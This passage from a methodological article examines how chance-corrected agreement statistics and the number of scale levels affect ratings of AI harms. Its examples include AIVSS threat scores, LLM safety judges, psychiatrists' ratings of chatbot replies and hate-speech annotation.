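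Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the 90 conversations that both raters called "low". Gwet takes lopsided ratings as a sign that the raters knew what they were doing. That may be right, but two raters who called nearly everything "low" out of habit would produce the same 90 matches, so the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

A calculation with raters of fixed skill shows what is right on each side. Suppose that each rater labels 95% of cases correctly, whether the true level is low or high, and that their errors are independent:

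| Share of cases that are truly high | Exact agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement on "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 30% |

The raters are equally skilled in both rows, so the fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.25 does not mean that they got worse. Critics are right that kappas from batches with different shares of severe cases are not comparable. But the label "high" did become less trustworthy, since 72% of each rater's "high" labels are false alarms when only 2% of cases are truly high. AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89, although neither the raters nor their labels improved.

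Kappa and specific agreement are more relevant to someone who uses ratings to find dangerous cases. AC1 better suits someone who wants to know how often raters would contradict each other over a typical batch, but exact agreement measures nearly the same thing and is easier to understand.

### Eight raters and the severity of threats to AI agents

The choice of statistic matters in a recent test of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates the severity of security threats to AI agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used AIVSS to score threats to agents that make payments. Eight people from universities and industry then independently scored 25 of those threats between them. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten, for a total of 120 ratings.

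The raters filled in 21 inputs for each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from them. Eleven inputs came from CVSS, a standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. The other ten were features of the agent, such as autonomy and tool use, scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers converted the CVSS inputs into a score out of 10, averaged it with the sum of the ten features and multiplied the result by 0.97. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 were medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 were high, with further bands below and above.

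Pairs of raters chose the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the band from the original scoring. With quadratic weights, AC2 was 0.984 (95% confidence interval 0.963 to 1.000) and alpha was 0.802 (0.520 to 0.978). Alpha's interval is consistent with anything from moderate to almost perfect agreement, while AC2's appears to be consistent only with almost perfect agreement.

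The quadratic weights account for much of AC2's high value. On a four-band scale from low to critical, they penalise a disagreement between neighbouring bands only one-ninth as much as a disagreement between the two ends. If all the mismatches were between neighbouring bands, weighted agreement would be above 99% before any correction for chance. In alpha, the one-ninth appears in both observed and expected disagreement, so it cancels out.

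If the two labels in the conversation example were "medium" and "high" on a four-level scale, and the raters never used the other two levels, quadratic AC2 would rise from 0.91 to 0.99, even though the raters disagreed about the same eight conversations. Quadratic kappa would stay at 0.29.

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the lower end of AC2's interval would be at least 0.61. This test was very easy to pass. If raters assigned bands at random, with 75% medium and 25% high, their alpha would be about zero, but their quadratic AC2 on a four-band scale would be 0.93. If the real raters had used only those two bands, in those proportions, their exact agreement of 92.3% would imply an alpha of about 0.79 and an AC2 of about 0.99, close to the reported figures. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61 is not a validated cut-off for quadratic AC2, and they interpret AC2 together with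 alpha and exact agreement.

The study's alpha is still respectable, and it included threats near the cut-off for "high", which made the test harder. But it reports agreement only on the bands, not on the 21 inputs, and the inputs can differ widely within a band. For a threat with a CVSS score of 6.0, a rater whose ten features added up to 2.5 would get a final score of 4.1, and one whose features added up to 8.0 would get 6.8. Both scores are medium. Raters can also disagree about several features in opposite directions and reach the same total. The study therefore supports the claim that different people would usually assign a threat to the same band, but it does not show that they would agree on why the threat is severe, which matters to anyone who uses the inputs to choose a safeguard.

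### Six model judges and six safety questions

Raw and chance-corrected figures can even rank safety criteria in different orders. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six model judges answer six yes/no questions about responses written by GPT-4o-Mini. In English, 300 responses dealt with advice in regulated fields such as finance or with automated decisions about people, and 56 dealt with violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers also translated the material into five other languages. This was agreement among the judges themselves, with no human ratings for comparison. The English results were:

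| Question about the response | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
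| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed about helpfulness 90% of the time in both categories, yet alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. Among the advice responses, the question about explanations had the second-lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha. The judges had split more evenly between "yes" and "no" on that question, so their 77% agreement was further above what chance would produce.

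The figures for refusals are less informative than they look. Six judges form 15 pairs, so 300 responses give 4,500 pairs of answers. If raw agreement was 99.8%, only about ten of those pairs differed. The alpha of 0.40 would then depend on a handful of responses, and one more disagreement could change it noticeably.

A single strict judge can produce most of the negative alpha for the safety of advice, so the result does not mean that the judges answered at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were more lenient. If five judges called every response safe and a sixth called four in five unsafe, raw agreement would be 73% and alpha would be −0.15. An alpha that low indicates that the judges differ over what "safe" means, and a clearer definition may improve agreement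 more than a better model would.

The researchers also checked whether each judge gave the same answer when a response was translated. On the safety of advice, GPT-4o-Mini gave every response the same verdict in every language, so its raw agreement with itself was 100% and alpha could not be calculated. Command-A had 98.7% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.09. Haiku had the lowest raw agreement of the six, 80.0%, and the highest alpha, 0.58. A developer who used raw agreement to pick the most consistent judge would have chosen GPT-4o-Mini, even though it never distinguished between responses.

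Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement alone can substantially overstate how consistent judges are, and they advise reporting it alongside a chance-corrected statistic such as alpha. They note that alpha can be low even when judges match often, if one label dominates. This complicates their comparison between categories. If nearly all the advice really was safe, the judges had few opportunities to recognise unsafe advice, and the low alphas are partly a result of the sample. The judges were small or older models by the standards of late 2026, so current models may agree more or less often, but the gap between raw agreement and alpha would remain wherever one label dominates.

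### Why "substantial" agreement has no fixed meaning

Landis and Koch originally labelled kappa values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" (the University of York's "good") and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. The labels are themselves a coarse scale, and the 0.61 in the AIVSS study is the lowest value labelled "substantial".

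Many researchers also apply labels such as "substantial" and "almost perfect" to AC1. According to Vach and Gerke, they followed *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. This practice can change a study's conclusion without any change in the ratings. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater matched a senior colleague on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Kappa was 0.630 ("substantial") and AC1 was 0.885 ("almost perfect"). *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* found a larger gap. For ratings of language and clarity, AC2 was 0.88 and alpha was 0.02, so the same agreement was either "almost perfect" or "slight". The researchers suggest that most summaries scored near the top of the scale and that the scale may not have distinguished well between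 them.

The labels don't carry over from kappa to AC1 because the two coefficients have different zero points. A kappa of zero means that the ratings are unrelated. In the conversation example, unrelated ratings would have an AC1 of 0.87, which counts as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke therefore reject using these labels for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. They leave open whether AC1 could have its own set of labels.

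The labels also don't carry over between scales, even for the same coefficient. Merging levels can move kappa across several of these bands, and so can a change in the share of severe cases, as the calculation with equally skilled raters showed. Raters with a "fair" kappa for a rare, severe harm could be better than raters with a "substantial" kappa for a common, mild one.

The labels also don't show how uncertain the coefficient is. Gwet has proposed choosing a label only after allowing for the coefficient's standard error, and *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applied this method to AC2. The method can lead to a more cautious label, but it doesn't solve the problem of different zero points.

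### What to report

The full table of ratings is the most useful thing to publish, as it shows which level dominates and where raters disagree. With many raters, the table can pool all pairs of raters.

The next statistic to report is specific agreement on each level, especially the levels that lead to action. In the five-level harm table that illustrated merging, overall agreement is 44%, but specific agreement is 60% at levels 1 and 5, 35% at levels 2 and 4, and 30% at level 3. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* likewise recommends checking kappa for each category, because a misleadingly low value in one can be hard to spot in the overall kappa.

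Every coefficient needs a confidence interval, and the interval for kappa is often very wide when severe cases are rare. For the 100 conversations, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. Rating more conversations may not help. If the raters assessed another 900 and both called every one "low", the interval would still run from about −0.02 to 0.67. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* makes the general point that, with two raters, some patterns of ratings leave a standard error above 0.3 however many cases they rate. AgreeStat treats this as a reason to prefer AC1. It is also a reason to collect more cases that are likely to be severe, as long as the researcher states what share of the sample they make up, because kappa will usually be higher in such a sample than in one of everyday cases.

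It helps to report two coefficients with different chance corrections, such as kappa or alpha alongside AC1 or AC2. Quarfoot and Levine found that the two kinds give similar values when cases are spread evenly over the levels and differ more as the spread becomes less even, so a large gap is a sign that one level dominates. A report on the 100 conversations could state that the raters agreed on 92, that each rated six "high", and that both gave that rating to the same two. It would then give a kappa of 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.65) and an AC1 of 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97). Where a formula produces the levels, as in AIVSS, the report should also give agreement on each input.

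## How many levels a scale should have

More levels let raters record smaller differences between cases. But each extra level adds a cut-off that someone has to define and teach, and raters may not apply it consistently. Survey research hasn't settled how many levels work best. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews studies in which extra levels improved ratings and others in which very fine scales made them less consistent.

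### A simulation that favours about seven levels

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, simulated pairs of clinical raters using scales with 2 to 100 levels. Each pair scored 200 cases, and the researchers ran each condition 10,000 times. They measured reliability with a version of the ICC that is equivalent to quadratic kappa. Reliability was lowest with two levels, rose most between two and three, and hardly rose after seven. In one condition, it was 0.54 with seven levels and 0.59 with 100.

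Cicchetti and colleagues say this result applies when the levels divide up a continuous quantity and the researcher has no better information about how many levels suit it. More importantly, the simulation held exact agreement at a chosen rate, such as 60%, however many levels the scale had. But 60% agreement is barely better than guessing on a two-level scale and far better than guessing on a 100-level one. Real raters match less often when they have more levels to choose from.

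This assumption nearly determines the result. If raters use all $k$ levels equally often and their mismatches fall evenly over the other levels, quadratic kappa is

$$\frac{p_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With $p_o$ at 0.6, the formula gives 0.53 for seven levels and 0.60 for 100, within about 0.01 of the simulation. Chance agreement, $1/k$, drops from 50% with two levels to 14% with seven, and adding more levels can only lower it by another 14 points. The plateau therefore comes from the arithmetic of chance agreement and is not evidence of how finely people can judge.

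A fairer comparison keeps the raters' underlying estimates fixed and varies only the number of levels. The last column of this table does so for the two raters in the earlier normal model, whose estimates correlate at 0.6:

| Levels | Quadratic kappa if exact agreement stays at 60% | Quadratic kappa if the raters' estimates stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
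| 7 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Two levels are still the worst choice, but the loss is much smaller, and five levels are enough to get most of the gain. Neither column accounts for raters becoming less consistent as the scale gets longer, so both favor long scales.

### What coarse ratings lose

Finer ratings may also be more useful for training AI models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. Participants used five levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether a response was toxic. The researchers then merged the two "agree" levels and the two "disagree" levels to make a three-level version. For a two-level version, they also dropped the neutral ratings.

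They trained seven models on each version with direct preference optimisation, a method that pushes a model towards the better-rated response in a pair. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores were lower than before training by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

There is moderate evidence that five levels are better than two. The p-value is 0.0141, which would only just be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The paper calls the other two differences, between five levels and three and between three and two, marginal. But it gives a p-value of 0.0140 for five levels against three, which doesn't fit that description and may be a misprint.

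The experiment tests what happens when a researcher merges levels after the ratings are collected. It doesn't show that raters should have five levels to choose from, because all of them did. Some of the effect may come from having less data, since the two-level version lost the neutral ratings. Merging also creates ties, and when responses tie, there is no better one to learn from. Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies collect ratings on each scale directly.

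Another part of the experiment gives a reason not to choose a scale just to raise agreement. Raters gave different ratings to the same response about 85% of the time. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training on unanimous cases alone. The dataset of unanimous cases was smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

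Forecasting gives a more direct test of what coarse scales lose, because events eventually show how accurate the estimates were. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions. The forecasters had given numerical probabilities. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of its level on a coarser scale and calculated how much this raised the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts. The table gives the average increase, with the median in brackets:

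| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven official US intelligence levels | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentages are large partly because their original errors were small, but coarse scales clearly discard the most information from the best forecasters.

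The last two rows both have seven levels, yet the official scale cost superforecasters far less. Its levels are narrower at the ends, with the lowest covering only 1 to 5%. This matters because rounding does the most damage to extreme probabilities. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

For an event with a 2% chance, a forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. Rounding it to 3%, the middle of the lowest official level, makes the score 0.5% worse. Seven equal levels would round it to 7.1% and make the score 13% worse, while a two-level scale would round it to 25% and make the score 270% worse. For rare but severe AI harms, the position of the lowest cut-offs can therefore matter more than the number of levels.

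These results may not fully apply to AI risk. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, the forecasters were volunteers, and the researchers rounded numerical answers instead of asking people to choose from a coarser scale. But nobody required the forecasters to be so precise, and about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, which allows 21 levels.

### The case for fewer levels

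The same study suggests that many people can't make use of a long scale. For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues found the fewest levels they could round the forecasts to without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 levels. The researchers' regression implies between three and four for an average forecaster outside that group. The method can underestimate the number for people who made few forecasts, because small losses are harder to detect in their data. One hour of training in probabilistic reasoning raised the number by about two-thirds of a level, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

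Raters can also use the same levels very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgements, annotators rated images on five levels. One annotator chose the lowest or highest level for 10% of ratings and another for 81%, and annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared images in pairs, but pairwise comparisons don't show whether the better image is good enough.

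Raters who differ from each other may still be individually consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-level scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. No rating moved by more than one level, and the average change was 0.21 to 0.33 levels, depending on the kind of similarity, so at least two-thirds of the repeated ratings were identical. Different annotators were more than one level apart in 16 to 22% of comparisons. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, shared examples and training may help more than removing levels.

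The number of levels can also affect the scores that model judges give. Jo and colleagues had five language models score texts for toxicity, sentiment and political leaning on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and varied whether the scales included negative numbers and whether they allowed fractions. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into equal thirds. Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different third, and a detailed rubric did not reduce that share.

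Some of these moves are unavoidable. A model can score a text 0.30 on a 21-point scale, which is in the lowest third. A three-point scale without fractions has only 0, 0.5 and 1, and the nearest of these is 0.5, in the middle third. Even so, scores from scales of different lengths are not interchangeable, and a developer who changes the scale midway through a project could mistake the resulting shift in scores for a change in risk.

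Some people also worry that precise numbers make a guess look more rigorous than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that experts often justify vague estimates by saying that precise ones could bias analysts or decision-makers, but that researchers had rarely tested this claim rigorously.

Cost and purpose may be the best reasons for a short scale. If a developer uses harm ratings only to decide whether to block a response, only one cut-off matters. The developer could train raters on cases close to it and spend the money saved on more raters per response. The developer can also combine several yes-or-no ratings into a finer score. In the toxicity dataset that Jo and colleagues used, up to ten people judged each comment, and its score was the share who called it toxic or very toxic. But such a score measures how many people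 object as well as how strongly, so a comment that everyone considers mildly toxic gets the maximum.

A higher agreement figure is a poor reason to choose a short scale. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) defines agreement as the share of annotators who chose the most common rating for a text. Merging five levels into two raised that share from about 50% to about 72%. Most texts had five annotators, and five people flipping coins would average 69% on this measure. The merged figure is hardly better than chance, although the researchers found that ratings were reliable once they combined several annotators.

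### A nine-level scale for AI errors

*ERRORQUAKE*, the study of AI errors in which two model judges had low kappas, is a useful test of whether nine levels are too many. Its scale runs from 0 (a correct answer) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps, and its rubric includes three worked examples for each level.

The scale's low chance agreement can't explain why the judges' linear kappa is only 0.285 and their quadratic kappa only 0.374, because lower chance agreement gives a higher kappa for the same observed agreement. If two judges match on 40% of answers and use every level equally often, plain kappa is 0.10 on three levels, 0.25 on five and 0.33 on nine. A longer scale does make exact matches rarer, which can lower plain kappa and, to a lesser extent, linear kappa, but it usually raises quadratic kappa.

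Human experts also did much better with the same nine levels. Three of them rated 519 answers, and each pair reached a quadratic kappa of 0.65 or 0.66. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose those answers to cover a range of severities, which tends to raise kappa. But other evidence suggests that the judges had trouble applying the scale. An expert reviewed 340 answers that judges had scored 2.0, a "moderate error", and found that 33.5% deserved only 0 or 0.5, compared with 13.7% for human raters. The judges often mistook long or hedged answers for wrong ones.

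Nine levels may still have been too many. In a pilot, a human rater reliably distinguished only six of them. The rater used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 less often than the whole numbers, and the model judges used them even less. This evidence is a better argument for a shorter scale than the low kappas are.

The paper nevertheless treats all nine levels as necessary, because merging them changed its main result, a ranking of models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity increases. The ranking from a seven-level scale correlated with the original at only 0.43, and the ranking from a five-level scale at 0.16. The extra levels may contain valuable information, but the ranking method is also fragile in other ways. With the default settings, larger models had relatively more severe errors, but fixing the severity at which the calculation starts reversed this relationship. The ranking depends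 on distinctions that raters rarely make, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Choosing and testing the levels

A designer can start with the decisions the scale has to support. If one score triggers a human review and a higher one stops a release, the scale should include both cut-offs, even if they are hard to apply. Five to seven levels are a reasonable starting point for trained human raters. If the scale measures a probability, raters can give a number and the designer can derive the level from it.

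The next step is to pilot the scale with more levels than the designer expects to keep. The pilot needs cases from the whole range of severity, including invented ones if severe harms are rare. Otherwise, if raters don't use the top level, the designer can't tell whether they failed to recognise severe cases or had none to rate. Raters should also score some cases twice, some time apart, so that the designer can distinguish each rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters.

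The designer can then check how often each rater used each level, and whether higher levels correspond to more of the quantity being rated. A Rasch model like Sachdeva and Boudol's can reveal cut-offs that are out of order. If an outside measure exists, such as the cost of past incidents, its average should rise from each level to the next.

Two neighbouring levels are good candidates for merging if no decision depends on the difference between them and raters still confuse them after the designer has improved the definitions. The designer should write down these reasons and decide on the merger before calculating agreement, since some mergers nearly always raise kappa. Testing the final scale on new cases then gives an agreement figure that did not influence the design.

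Researchers who keep the original ratings can still simplify the scale later. For *TADDLE* (2026), a system that detects poor AI-written peer reviews, two annotators rated the quality of 90 reviews on five levels. The researchers could report both a quadratic kappa of 0.73 for the full scale and a kappa of 0.64 for a split between levels 1–3 and 4–5. To separate only the very worst reviews later, they could move the split without collecting new ratings.

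## What annotators disagree about when they rate harmful content

A coarse scale doesn't guarantee high agreement, even among experts who train together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental-health problems. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages. The topics ranged from suicidal thoughts and delusions to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the researchers varied how severe each problem was and how directly the message described it.

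The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and comparing practice ratings. Each of them then scored every reply on eight questions, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it:

| Question | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
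| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Pooled over all questions, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the things rated. The pooled figure is higher than the ICC for six of the eight questions, probably because it also counts differences between the questions. Pairs of psychiatrists chose the same level for only 32 to 38% of ratings. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to 0.525. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.8 would take eleven psychiatrists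 per reply.

The alphas for severity and likelihood of harm were near zero partly because most replies were apparently safe. Average severity scores lay between 3.9 and 4.7, where 4 stands for minor omissions and 5 for no foreseeable harm. The replies the psychiatrists rated therefore varied little, which lowers alpha. This makes the study weaker evidence of how well they would agree on replies that really were dangerous.

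Some of the largest disagreements were on the highest-stakes topics. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance of a reply's three ratings from their mean. This was 0.602 levels for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it is modest. The distances are also averaged over all eight questions, so the gap may come from disagreement about empathy or boundaries as much as about danger.

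### What the psychiatrists said

Interviews after the rating showed that the three raters had different priorities. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and passed most replies that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

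The raters' priorities differed most on boundaries. Rater C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Few replies did so, and C gave 92% of all replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

The alpha of −0.203 for this question does not mean that C's scores fell when A's rose. If one rater always answers 4 and another always answers 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither reacts to the replies. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so knowing A's rating barely helps predict C's.

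Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values, and that discussion could settle it only if someone abandoned a defensible clinical view. That is plausible when annotators disagree about whether a chatbot must always identify itself. But the rubric also made agreement harder, because its levels combine two requirements. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while Level 4 describes one that states the model's role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Asking two yes-or-no questions, one about disclosure and one about referral, would probably produce much higher agreement about what a reply contains and let the developer decide separately what to require.

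The paper seems to misinterpret the harm scores. Rater C gave the highest scores on both harm questions, which the paper takes to mean that C saw the most potential harm. But in the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, so C apparently saw the least. (If C had read the scale backwards, C would have considered nearly every reply potentially lethal.) C was therefore the strictest rater on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, which fits poorly with the paper's description of C as consistently demanding.

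Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't separate differences of opinion from a rater's own inconsistency. Agreement also depended on which model wrote the replies. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 levels for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. Agreement measured on one model's outputs therefore may not apply to another's.

### Estimating strictness with a Rasch model

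Interviews are slow, and raters may not know why they chose a level. With the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol used for hate speech, researchers can identify some kinds of disagreement from the ratings alone. The log-odds of a rater choosing a level over the one below equal the case's score minus the sum of the question's difficulty, the rater's strictness and a step value for that pair of levels. A log-odds of 0 means the two levels are equally likely, and a log-odds of 1 means the higher level is 2.7 times as likely.

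Suppose that a question has a difficulty of 0 and three levels, low, medium and high. The step value is −1 from low to medium and +1 from medium to high. A lenient rater, L, has a strictness of −1, and a strict rater, S, has a strictness of +1. For a comment with a score of 1, L's log-odds are:

- medium over low: 1 − 0 − (−1) − (−1) = 3, which makes medium about 20 times as likely as low
- high over medium: 1 − 0 − (−1) − 1 = 1, which makes high about 2.7 times as likely as medium

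The three levels therefore have relative weights of 1, 20 and 55. Dividing each by their sum gives L a 1% chance of choosing low, 27% of choosing medium and 72% of choosing high. The same steps give S chances of 21%, 58% and 21%. The table shows the most likely level for comments with four different scores:

| Comment's score | L's most likely level | S's most likely level |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Low (72%) | Low (95%) |
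| −1 | Medium (58%) | Low (72%) |
| 1 | High (72%) | Medium (58%) |
| 3 | High (95%) | High (72%) |

L and S respond to the same thing in the comments and never rank two comments in opposite orders. If each always chose the most likely level and the four scores were equally common, they would still match on only half the comments, and the difference in strictness would account for every mismatch. Their ratings would have a correlation of 0.82 but a kappa of 0.27.

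A researcher doesn't know the comments' true scores, but can still estimate the difference in strictness. On a question with only two levels, "yes" and "no", the model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{L yes, S no})}{P(\text{L no, S yes})} = \frac{e^{\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_L - \tau}}{e^{\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_S - \tau}} = e^{\alpha_S - \alpha_L}$$

The comment's score, $\theta_n$, cancels, so the mismatches alone give the difference in strictness, $\alpha_S - \alpha_L$. If only L says "yes" to 37 comments and only S says "yes" to five, the difference in strictness is the natural logarithm of 37/5, or 2.0. Software for these models extends the method to many raters, questions and levels.

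Psychiatrist C was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm, which a single strictness value per rater would not describe. For such cases, Sachdeva and Boudol add an interaction term, an extra amount of strictness for one rater on one question. A large interaction term suggests that the rater understands that question differently from other raters, so the question is a good place to begin an interview.

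### Agreement on a scale that doesn't work

The comments Sachdeva and Boudol used came from Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. Nine questions had five levels. The last was whether the comment was hate speech, and its options were "yes", "no" and "unclear".

People had not used all these levels in a consistent order, so the scale that Sachdeva and Boudol fitted to the human ratings merged many of them. It kept five levels for only two questions and reduced five questions, including the one about hate speech, to two levels. The next table compares the merged scale with how nine language models used the original five levels:

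| Question | Levels kept for people | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Models' step values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | 0.779 | 0.860 | In order |
| Respect | 5 | 0.810 | 0.874 | In order |
| Insult | 4 | 0.724 | 0.842 | One out of order |
| Attack or defence | 4 | 0.710 | 0.759 | In order |
| Humiliation | 3 | 0.635 | 0.820 | In order |
| Inferior or superior status | 2 | 0.542 | 0.734 | One out of order |
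| Dehumanisation | 2 | 0.553 | 0.723 | No overall order |
| Call for violence | 2 | 0.697 | 0.758 | No overall order |
| Call for genocide | 2 | 0.640 | 0.547 | No overall order |

The models' ratings agreed almost equally well on attacks (alpha 0.759) and calls for violence (alpha 0.758), so alpha alone could not show that only the question about attacks had a working five-level scale. The comparison is slightly loose, because the alphas come from 70 heavily rated comments and the step values from a set of 5,990.

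The example with L and S shows what happens when steps are out of order. For a comment exactly in the middle of a rater's scale, steps of −1 and +1 give "medium" a 58% chance. If the steps are +1 and −1 instead, the chance falls to 16%, and "low" and "high" get 42% each. "Medium" is then not the most likely level for any comment score. Comments rated at a higher level are still worse on average, but raters mostly move straight from "low" to "high" as comments get worse.

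Raters can agree closely on a five-level question about whether a comment calls for violence while treating it as a yes-or-no question. If they all recognise a call for violence and answer only "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", alpha will be high, but the middle levels will add little. That would be harmless in a content filter that only has to catch calls for violence, but it would matter to a researcher who read the average rating as a measure of how violent comments are.

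The number of usable levels also depends on who is rating. Models used all five levels of the humiliation scale in order, but the human ratings supported only three. A scale that works for people may therefore need refitting before a model judge uses it, and vice versa.

Thirty of the 90 combinations of model and question had significant interaction terms, which showed where models and people differed. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall strictness would predict, and they were generally less likely to call one dehumanising, violent or genocidal. In one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of people and of models saw violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models saw a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the questions about extreme content more literally.

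A model's strictness can depend on the order of the questions. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels fell by almost half. The four models that became stricter had the lowest scores on a general capability index, so more capable models may be less sensitive to question order.

### What pooled labels hide

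A Rasch model can adjust for strictness, but a developer may not want to remove every difference between raters, because some people have experience that helps them recognise a harm. A majority vote or an average also loses that information.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more ratings per conversation than most projects do, partly to preserve these differences. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for poor-quality work. The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about safety problems, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

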